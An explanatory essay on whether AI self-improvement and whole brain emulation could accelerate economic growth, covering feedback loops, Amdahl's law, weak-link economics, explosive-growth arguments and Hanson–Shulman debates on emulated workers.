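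For example, suppose 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and 1% better hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either one would fade if the other stood still, since 0.8 is below 1. But when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and the largest eigenvalue is 1.1. If they advance together, they behave like a single technology with p = 1.1.

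*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that organisations that share their improvements can form an accelerating loop of AI improvement, even if none of them could sustain one alone.

Davidson and colleagues ran what they describe as a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result shows that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal, because it strengthens feedback loops that also benefit from faster software progress. They say the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

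The six years aren't a forecast from today, because AI hasn't fully automated software research. Ord's argument about generation times applies even more strongly here, since chip factories take much longer to build than software takes to train. Growth could therefore accelerate for a long time without reaching a mathematical singularity. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their main calculation, partly because they expect them to be slower than the software loop.

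AI companies can buy the chips before AI has noticeably raised economic output, though, because outside investors who expect a large gain fund much of their research. If those expectations fell, the companies might have to stop expanding even while their software was still improving.

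## Would faster AI progress speed up the rest of technology?

AI researchers can often test new software within hours or days, while drug developers may wait years to learn whether patients live longer. Automated researchers could therefore improve AI very quickly while medicine, energy and manufacturing advanced only a little faster than before. How much faster would depend on which steps stayed as slow as they are now, and on whether automated researchers could make some of those steps unnecessary.

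### Thinking and waiting

Suppose a project takes 50 weeks. The researchers spend 40 weeks thinking and ten weeks waiting for ten one-week experiments that have to run one after another. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 14 weeks, so it is 3.6 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take ten weeks. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: because waiting takes up 20% of the original time, faster thinking can make the project at most five times as fast.

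But the researchers may have needed ten experiments only because careful planning took so much time. If thinking took almost no time, they could simulate most of the possibilities first. If that made five experiments unnecessary, the project would take five weeks and be ten times as fast as it was originally. With better design, they might then get the same information from three experiments. If two of those didn't depend on each other, a second laboratory could run them side by side, and the project would take two weeks, making it 25 times as fast as the original.

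Each of these methods has limits. A simulation is useful only if people understand the system well enough to trust the results, and checking a simulator takes experiments. More laboratories cost money and don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Learning whether a drug is safe after five years of use takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts later harm.

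### Research as a collection of tasks

Benjamin Jones, the economist who tried to quantify the "marginal returns to intelligence", models a laboratory with a fixed budget and many different tasks. It gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The rate of progress is an average of what the laboratory achieves on all the tasks, and it depends heavily on the kind of average used. If two tasks both start at 1 and one improves a millionfold, their arithmetic average rises to about 500,000. Their harmonic average, which is how Amdahl's law combines speeds, stays below 2 because the slow task dominates it.

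About two-thirds of spending on research and development goes to labour. Jones treats the remaining third as spending on machines and asks what would happen if they became infinitely productive. With a harmonic average, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. A third of the work would no longer take any time, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also move the third of its budget that it saves to the other tasks, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast again. If AI could do only half of the machines' share, because the laboratory still needed centrifuges, telescopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

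The same formula predicts a larger speedup for the 50-week project. If thinking took up 80% of the budget as well as 80% of the time, making it free and instant would speed up the project 25-fold instead of fivefold. But this assumes that spending more can shorten the experiments, and spending more doesn't make a cell culture grow faster.

Much larger gains are possible in this model if AI also takes over tasks that people now do. The table shows the maximum speed-up if AI is infinitely good at everything it does.

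| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| All | no limit |

For AI to make progress ten times as fast, it has to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do, however intelligent it is. If it does 60% of them, machines must also become about 100 times as productive, while if it does 80%, about ten times is enough. Jones therefore doubts that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would transform a field in which most human tasks can't be done on a computer. He accepts that it could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

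The evidence for using a harmonic average is suggestive. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that the average for the typical field was close to harmonic. But that study compared people in research teams, and machines may combine differently. Jones, an economist, adds that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better.

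However, computers took over only a narrow set of tasks in economics, while an automated researcher would by definition take over nearly all of the thinking. In Jones's terms, replacing an experiment with a simulation also automates another task. New tools sometimes create new work, so the number of tasks left for people can also grow.

### Weak links in the economy

Faster research in one field raises living standards only as far as the rest of the economy allows. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but has not made anyone 100 million times as productive. He calls the tasks that hold the others back "weak links" and expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

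According to Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If it became free and unlimited tomorrow, they calculate that output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less with their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider infinitely productive machines doing half of all labour, roughly the work people do at a computer, which is worth a third of the economy. Output would then rise by less than a fifth.

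That result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5, output would rise by half, at 0.75 it would more than triple, and at 1 it would have no limit. The calculation also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If everything the economy now spends on those tasks could go to the remaining ones and be equally useful there, output would rise by almost 80% even at an elasticity of 0.3. Most office workers couldn't quickly become electricians or nurses, so the immediate gain would probably be closer to the original result.

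Over decades, the effect on growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, and ideas make further automation worthwhile. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

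Neither simulation is a forecast. The fast one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they used ChatGPT's estimates, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If tasks became automated half as quickly as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

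Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas companies would direct research at whichever bottleneck was costing them the most. He would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, and a separate feedback loop for AI that improves AI. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Charles Jones allows for.

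These objections mostly concern how soon the weak links disappear. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly. Growth could stay modest until the 2040s, as he expects, and still explode later.

### From software to factories

Robots are the most direct way to remove the physical bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a route from better software to an economy that builds its own workers. The software stage could be the quickest. People who expect a fast take-off think this stage would last three months to a year, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

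Much of chip design also happens on computers. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that an AI system has already improved circuits in production chips. But a better design is useful only after a factory has made the chips, and a new factory takes years to build and equip. Until then, AI companies can run better software on the chips they have and compete for what existing factories produce. According to 80,000 Hours, annual production of AI chips is doubling roughly every year.

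Companies would have good reason to make more chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20, its owner can soon pay for more chips. Past investment in the industry also led to a lot of progress. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold (about four doublings), while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold (about 20 doublings). Those gains came mostly from decades of cumulative work on smaller transistors, so they don't show that the same progress could happen in a few years.

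80,000 Hours expects this loop to run down without robots. Once everyone has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it costs. Robots would let AI systems run laboratories, assemble machines and build power stations. The world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that they could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. American car makers made a similar switch to aircraft in the Second World War, but they already had working designs, and nobody yet has a robot that can do most manual jobs.

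In the last stage, robots build the factories, solar panels and chip plants that produce more robots. An economy today can double its machines but not its workers, so extra machines add less and less. If it can build workers too, doubling everything roughly doubles output. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch AI models in which total output grows by 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. The time needed to reproduce the whole chain, from mines and power supply to finished robots, limits the pace. 80,000 Hours expects the hardware and robot loops to take five to 20 years, compared with months for software.

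### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by 30% a year, doubling about every two years and eight months. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines three arguments that AI could cause such growth, assuming that AI can do nearly all the work that people do.

One argument is that ideas add to the gains from more workers and machines. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and research, the workers and machines alone double output. Based on past American productivity growth, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that doubling research raises productivity by about 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold in total. The economy can then invest 2.5 times as much in the next round. Growth accelerates even if some shortages of land or materials mean that doubling workers and machines raises output by only 60%.

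Another argument is that growth could accelerate without new ideas, because companies could add digital workers so cheaply. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that price, their model reaches 30% growth if the economy saves a fifth of its income, a normal rate. But estimates of the brain's computation differ widely, and if the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. Falling hardware prices would reduce this problem over time, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

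Erdil and Besiroglu's last argument is that even a one-time gain could be huge. If AI took over 90% of tasks, all available workers and machines moved to the remaining 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output would rise about 100-fold. That is growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, but less than 10% a year if spread over 50. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments because it assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI for the automated tasks.

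### What could prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu think each of the main objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own. The most familiar objection is that land, energy or raw materials would run out. They reply that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Even if output could grow only 100-fold before reaching such limits, that would allow almost 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Factories are a tighter constraint, since the fastest growth Erdil and Besiroglu find in China's history is about 15% in a year, half the rate that explosive growth requires.

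In a 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) strengthen the reply about resources. They calculate that if machines replace all labour while natural resources keep earning 5% of income, output no longer grows faster than exponentially, but its steady growth rate still rises more than tenfold. This assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources. If they can't, resources eventually halt growth, though probably not soon.

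Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research alone has a much less certain effect on growth than automating production. In almost any standard model, growth rises sharply if machines can build more machines, but the growth rate may remain bounded if machines only do research. So a world with millions of AI scientists and few capable robots could have much faster discovery in some fields without explosive economic growth.

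Slow automation could also spread the gains over too many years for growth to be explosive. If output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth averages only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable economic effects and full automation. They add that if machines take over 1% of tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Jones and Tonetti's simulations follow the same pattern, but in the slower one growth is still below 3% a year in 2100.

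Another objection is that people may never trust AI with important decisions, because developers can't make it reliably do what they intend. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could prevent explosive growth if people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were about a third. Output would then rise about eightfold in total, which would be explosive only if it happened within eight years. They considered that elasticity unfavourably low, but Jones and Tonetti have since used 0.3 as their main value. If the newer figure is right, the objection deserves more weight than Erdil and Besiroglu gave it.

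Regulation could have a similar effect. Governments might cap the largest training runs, use copyright law to keep data from AI companies, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu expect that governments would struggle to keep such rules in place for decades, because AI would offer huge economic and military advantages and would become cheaper to train each year. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, rather than to nuclear power, which regulation held back more successfully.

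They also point out that Britain banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but failed to keep its technology from spreading abroad. Those laws tried to stop foreigners from using the machines, however, while a rule that doctors must approve every diagnosis limits the use of AI within the country. Many countries already enforce such rules. Weak links also make modest rules more powerful, because requiring human approval can slow a whole process even if AI does everything else.

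Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that widespread automation followed by explosive growth has about an even chance of happening this century. They warn against putting much confidence in that number, because their models describe economies very different from any economists have observed.

### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption depends on how fast people can change their habits, organisations and laws, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains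 came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their factories around electricity.

80,000 Hours replies that a digital worker could take over an existing job without any redesign, so it would spread much faster than electricity did. This would require AI that can do a complete job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters, using a model in which AI can carry out several adjacent steps as one chain. In a ten-step process, people have to take over five times if AI can do every second step, but only once if it can do nine steps in a row. A small improvement in AI that joins two chains can therefore save a company much more labour than earlier improvements did, so years of disappointing gains wouldn't rule out a sudden rise.

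*From AGI to ASI*, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, suggests a possibility between slow adoption and a single explosion. If AI progress keeps accelerating, there may be a series of transformative changes as AI makes breakthroughs in different fields, rather than one large step when AI reaches human level. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is.

They also describe a change that could happen even if the best AI systems got no more capable. They estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Work that only the richest companies can afford today, such as searching for a mathematical proof with thousands of AI agents, would become routine. They call this "cognitive industrialization" and expect tasks that still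 need people to become the new bottlenecks.

### What has happened in programming

Programming is a good place to look for these effects because AI can already write much of the code and programmers don't have to wait for laboratory work. In a 2026 field study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline.

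Amdahl's law would predict a gap like the one between activity and releases if writing code were only part of the job. If coding originally took about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the work might include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing them.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that programmers are producing more code for each improvement, or making changes that nobody needs. Pull request counts have the same weakness, since a team can propose twice as many changes without delivering twice as much useful software. Also, 180% is the top of the range, so the gap may be smaller for a typical gain in coding.

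Even 30% more releases is a substantial gain for such a young technology. Teams can also reorganise, for example by using AI to test and review code as well as write it. If releases start to catch up with coding activity, the remaining steps were a temporary bottleneck, but if releases hardly move while coding activity keeps multiplying, programming has weak links that faster coding can't remove.

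## Why would whole brain emulation speed up growth, and how suddenly?

Programmers who use AI to write code still have to decide what to build and review the result. An emulated programmer could do the whole job, including the parts that nobody has managed to automate. Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines do the vast majority of tasks, and emulation could automate all desk work in one step.

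### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the standard technical plan. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, identify each cell and connection, and estimate how each one responds to signals. A computer would then run the model, linked to a simulated body or a robot. The slicing destroys the original brain, and scanning a living one in enough detail looks much harder.

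Whole brain emulation doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces intelligence. A program that imitates an old games console reproduces what the console's processor does with each instruction, and its author needn't know the rules of any of the games. Sandberg and Bostrom think that neuroscientists would similarly need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours.

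Emulation works only if the software can leave out everything below a certain size. A game console emulator can leave out the electric currents inside the console's chip, because only the ones and zeros affect the game. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because the smallest eddies eventually alter the largest. If brains have no cut-off either, whole brain emulation isn't feasible.

Nobody knows where the cut-off lies, and the computing power needed depends heavily on it. The table gives some of the 11 levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom consider, with their estimates for running one human brain at normal speed.

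| Level | What the model includes | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year when $1 million buys the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and connections | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the main chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
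| 8 | Also proteins and the states they are in | 10^27 | 100 million | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 310 trillion | 2111–2201 |

The years are extrapolations made in 2008. The earlier year in each range follows the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one follows the slower trend for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could afford the same machine 11 to 19 years sooner.

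Most of the workshop's participants thought a level of detail between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two thought less detail might be enough, and two others expected the first emulations to need level 8 or 9. Even if the majority is right, the necessary computing power is uncertain by a factor of ten million.

### Workers that factories can make

Hanson had begun to work out the economics in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*. Each extra machine normally adds less to output because workers are scarce. Emulations, like robots, would remove that shortage, because a factory that makes computers would in effect be making workers.

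Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a simple model of this, and he gives the full version in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. With his preferred numbers, output is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including buildings and education. Doubling K and M alone raises output by 43%, and doubling the number of workers as well brings the increase to 71%. Hanson chose numbers for which doubling every input less than doubles output, so that the model wouldn't exaggerate growth.

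At first, a computer able to replace a person costs more than the person's wages, so nobody buys one. Once it becomes cheap enough, investors keep adding emulated workers until these earn no more than other computers do. Labour then grows through investment, and its cost follows the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years (a fall of about 35% a year, continuously compounded).

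| Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Before emulation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better technology in general | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More people | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| Total | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Divided by the share of growth that reinvestment doesn't supply | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |

The division accounts for reinvestment, since a richer economy buys more machines and so grows further. After emulation, it can also buy workers, which makes the divisor smaller. World output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

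Falling computer prices account for most of this result. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the same formula would give 4.3% annual growth with emulations and 2.9% without. If their price halved every four years, growth with emulations would be 25%. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30% with computers at a fixed price, but only because doubling all the inputs in that model at least doubles output. Hanson's formula is also very sensitive to this assumption. When he raises the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time falls from 18 months to less than six months.

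The model optimistically assumes that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, but cautiously assumes that technology improves no faster after emulation than before. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves and computers get cheaper as the economy gains experience. In that version, if the exponent for human labour falls only from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and growth keeps accelerating. The model is too sensitive to such small changes to provide a forecast, but it shows that emulation could cause either a one-off speed-up or growth that never settles at a steady rate.

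Hanson's shorter doubling times depend on more than this model. He got his "week to a month" estimate by extrapolating past growth modes. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Even with cheap labour, an economy that doubled in a month would have to build a second set of power stations, chip factories and robots in that month.

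### Wages in an economy of copies

As long as emulations cost more than people, wages in Hanson's model rise along with output per person. Once emulations become cheaper, a worker can earn only as much as a computer doing the same job, so wages halve every two years. Output still grows by 45% a year because the number of emulated workers doubles about every ten months. Wages could easily fall below what a human needs to live. People who owned shares, land or computers could still become very rich, since the income from a constant fraction of the economy's capital would double every 18 months.

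Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes how Hanson develops this in *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulation). Most emulations would earn just enough to pay for energy and rented hardware, and faster ones would have to pay more. This depends on competition, because a company that owned all the emulations could limit their number and keep their wages high.

Hanson considers an exception for services that customers want from a real person. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that recorded yoga lessons haven't replaced yoga teachers and seem to have increased the demand for them. If such work kept an exponent of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages would first fall to about a fifth of their previous level, because the exponent for human labour would be a fifth of what it was. They would then rise again, and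 at that rate of growth would recover in a little over five years. People without savings would need help until then.

### Why copy a person at all?

Hanson's growth model doesn't distinguish emulations from AI systems that can do the same work. In a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader asked why anyone would scan a particular brain if developers with a good enough model of brains in general could raise a simulated baby instead.

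An emulated baby would still need an education. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical human being from one that retains most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. An emulation of the second kind, made from a 40-year-old scientist, could start work on the first day. Raising a baby for 25 years would take three months at 100 times human speed, but only if its teachers and surroundings ran equally fast. Scanning an adult would therefore save the most time when emulations were still slow and expensive.

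A scan would also capture what the scientist can't put into words, such as how she recognises a promising question or a suspicious measurement. Current AI is much better at solving stated problems than at choosing them, and nobody has a reliable way to train it to choose well. An employer who scanned a researcher with a long record of choosing well wouldn't need such a training method. In his talk *The Age of Em* (also the title of his book), Hanson says people would have to convince the emulation that it was an emulation, because a moment earlier it had been the person waiting for the scan.

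Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could get more work from an emulation than from the original person. People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or distracted. Technicians could save an emulation in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. A scientist who does two hours of excellent work a day and six hours at half that rate does the equivalent of five excellent hours. Copies that always started from her best state could do 24 excellent hours a day on the same hardware, almost five times as much.

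Shulman expects a severalfold gain for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer task, the employer could save a new copy of the emulation after it had read the background material, and start each part of the task from that copy. But the separate copies wouldn't remember one another's work. A mathematician who has spent a year on a proof knows which approaches failed and why, and copies that run for an hour would have to learn this from notes.

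Better training might bring a larger and more lasting benefit. An employer could teach thousands of identical copies by different methods, keep the most successful copy, and start the next round from it. Teachers can't do this with people, because no two pupils are the same and nobody can restart a pupil who has learned badly. The employer could test changes to the emulated brain itself in the same way, although Shulman expects most of these to cause impairment or mental illness.

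All of this requires emulations that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related copies a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks competition would favour such groups, since even a modest advantage matters when wages barely cover the rent of a computer. He also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But that person has one successor, whereas an emulation facing deletion would know that its last hour of experience was about to disappear.

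In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that ordinary contracts could achieve much of this. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to what resources each copy would receive and under what conditions that copy's life would end. He doubts that shared values would add much to large-scale cooperation, but he expects all the workers in a given range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained emulation.

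### Which piece comes last

An emulation needs enough computing power, a scanner that can image an entire brain in sufficient detail, and the neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. The price of the first emulations depends on which of these arrives last.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation runs as soon as someone can afford a large enough computer. That might cost $1 billion, far too much to replace an ordinary employee. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) takes $1 million as roughly the price at which emulations begin to compete with people. On the price trends in the 2008 roadmap, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million takes 11 to 19 years. The public would also have had plenty of warning. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a human, so emulated mice could have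 been running for 11 to 19 years before the first human emulation.

If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the necessary computers will already exist. Suppose the hardware for one emulation falls to $1 million, and researchers need another 20 years to learn how to interpret the scans. On the same trends, $1 million would by then buy enough hardware to run between 1,300 and 250,000 emulations. The owner could instead run fewer emulations at higher speed, to the extent that the hardware could divide up the work of one brain. Sandberg calls the unused capacity a "hardware overhang" and compares it to a scenario he and Shulman discussed in their 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*.

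Late scanning would have a similar effect, except that companies might make huge numbers of copies of a few scanned brains if the first scans were slow and expensive while computers were cheap.

Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures to estimate how likely each case is. For each one, he randomly chose the level of detail required, usually near level 5, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He fitted past computer prices with curves that eventually level off. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and take about a decade, and he allowed a much wider range for neuroscience. He then repeated the simulation with an older set of price data, and again with prices that keep falling at a constant rate.

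| | Main version | Older price data | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of the first emulation, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Computing power last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | rarely |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | rarely |
| Computing power never sufficient | 20% | 51% | never happens |

In the main version of his model, Sandberg found only a 2.4% chance of an emulation before 2040. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, $1 million bought at most one emulation at the start, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. In the other cases, the most typical futures had fewer than 1,000 emulations per $1 million, but the top quarter had several billion and the top tenth had 10^16. Sandberg questions how seriously to take the largest numbers, which occur when brains turn out to be unexpectedly simple and neuroscience is very late.

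Energy use could also make the speedup more gradual at first. In most of the simulated futures, the first emulation uses much more power than a human brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production. A company that had to build a power station for each emulated worker couldn't add workers quickly.

Sandberg says that the results largely reflect his own guesses. When he changes only the data on computer prices, the most likely last piece changes from computing power to neuroscience. The simulation therefore gives no reliable probability of a sudden arrival. Its more useful result is the link between the last piece and the number of copies, which holds for any dates.

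The simulation also keeps the necessary level of detail fixed in each future, so it leaves out a way for a gradual arrival to become sudden. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that early emulations may include more detail than they need, because nobody will yet know what to leave out. With a working emulation, researchers could remove details one at a time and check whether its behaviour changed. By the roadmap's estimates, moving from level 6 to level 5 would cut the necessary computing power 1,000-fold. If researchers managed that within two years, the cost of an emulation would fall from $1 billion to $1 million in that time instead of over 11 to 19 years.

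### When the copies improve emulation

Hanson, in *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), expects early savings of this size. In his account, rival projects take every shortcut they can while checking that the emulation stays sane, and costs fall by several orders of magnitude before further savings become hard to find. Companies begin to sell emulated labour when it costs much less than the wages of some profession, but regulatory approval and customer acceptance may take months or years. Hanson expects the economy to settle at a faster growth rate.

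Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), concerns what happens before that. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, a project can use copies of its own engineers to improve its emulations. He describes their progress with a simple equation:

ds/dt = h × e

Here s is the total research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Suppose 1,000 people worked for ten years, or 10,000 researcher-years in total, to produce the first affordable emulation. A project with enough hardware to run a million copies could do another 10,000 researcher-years of research in less than four days.

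Shulman argues that with enough hardware this becomes an explosion, but in his equation more hardware only shortens every step. Whether successive doublings of efficiency get faster or slower depends on how e responds to research, as it does for AI software. If each doubling of s doubles e (r is 1), efficiency doubles every two and a half days and growth is steady. If r is 0.5, the first doubling takes about a week, the next takes two weeks, and later ones take even longer.

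Even the fading feedback loop would bring dramatic gains at first. In about seven and a half months, emulations would become 32 times as cheap to run, so hardware that had run a million researchers could run 32 million. This assumes that a million copies do a thousand times as much useful work as 1,000 people. But some steps have to happen in order, such as checking whether a modified mind stays sane, which could take months of that mind's subjective time. Faster emulations would shorten the wait, so speed might matter more here than the number of copies.

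Yudkowsky, who took part in the same debate, doubted that anyone could make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper without understanding how they worked. Otherwise, he thought, emulations would just be people running on silicon, who would produce the same kind of progress faster. But a technology capable of such savings, he thought, could probably also make the minds more intelligent. Removing unnecessary detail by trial and error might be an exception, since it can cut costs without revealing how to improve a mind.

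### Would governments allow it?

Governments would have strong reasons to intervene. Shulman argued in the 2008 debate that emulation would push wages below human subsistence and upset the military balance between countries. He strongly doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave emulation to a private company. Hanson thought that countries would adopt emulation as they adopt other cheaper technologies. He expected a large black market if governments banned it, because emulated labour would be so profitable.

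In his 2010 paper, Shulman explains why regulation in a single country might not last. If the economy doubles every few weeks, a country that forbids emulation soon falls far behind one that permits it, and it may lift its ban to avoid this. The argument is weaker if growth is slower. If a country waited a year, a rival economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold, while one that doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's main example, would grow by about 60%, leaving time to negotiate.

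Enforcement would also depend on which part of the technology came last. If every emulation needed a $1 billion computer, inspectors would have only a few sites to watch. After a long hardware overhang, running one copy might cost only a few dollars, and anyone who stole the file could do it. Governments that wanted to control emulation would then need rules in place before the neuroscience was complete, when many people might still think the field had failed.

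### Do copies have new ideas?

Copies of one mind share the same blind spots, and they may also be unable to pool what they learn. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson warns that a superorganism made of short-lived copies of one central mind could be much less innovative. If one copy spends ten years on chemistry and another on law, there may be no way to merge their knowledge into a single mind. The organisation would then have to keep both specialists, whose values may drift apart, or use one generalist who is worse at both jobs.

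Copies would differ more from one another the longer they worked on different problems, but they would still share the original's temperament and early education. Companies could get much more variety by scanning more people. Copying 1,000 scientists 1,000 times each would use the same amount of hardware as copying one scientist a million times, and it would preserve disagreements like the one between Einstein and Bohr. Scanning that many people would be easy if scanning were cheap, but not if scanning were the last of the necessary technologies to be developed.

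Age is another limit. According to Reason, Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience, until they can no longer learn new skills. At 100 times human speed, an emulation would live through 50 years in six months. Its owner could restart it from the original scan, but the restarted copy would have to learn what had been discovered since then before it could contribute, and it would have more to learn if emulations were making discoveries faster.

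## How near is whole brain emulation, and could it come before comparable AI?

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on five species and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. It counts a model as an emulation only if the model behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might copy her style. But if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent something, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

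The table uses their figures.

| | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Wiring diagram so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–500 | 1 mm³, mostly unchecked |
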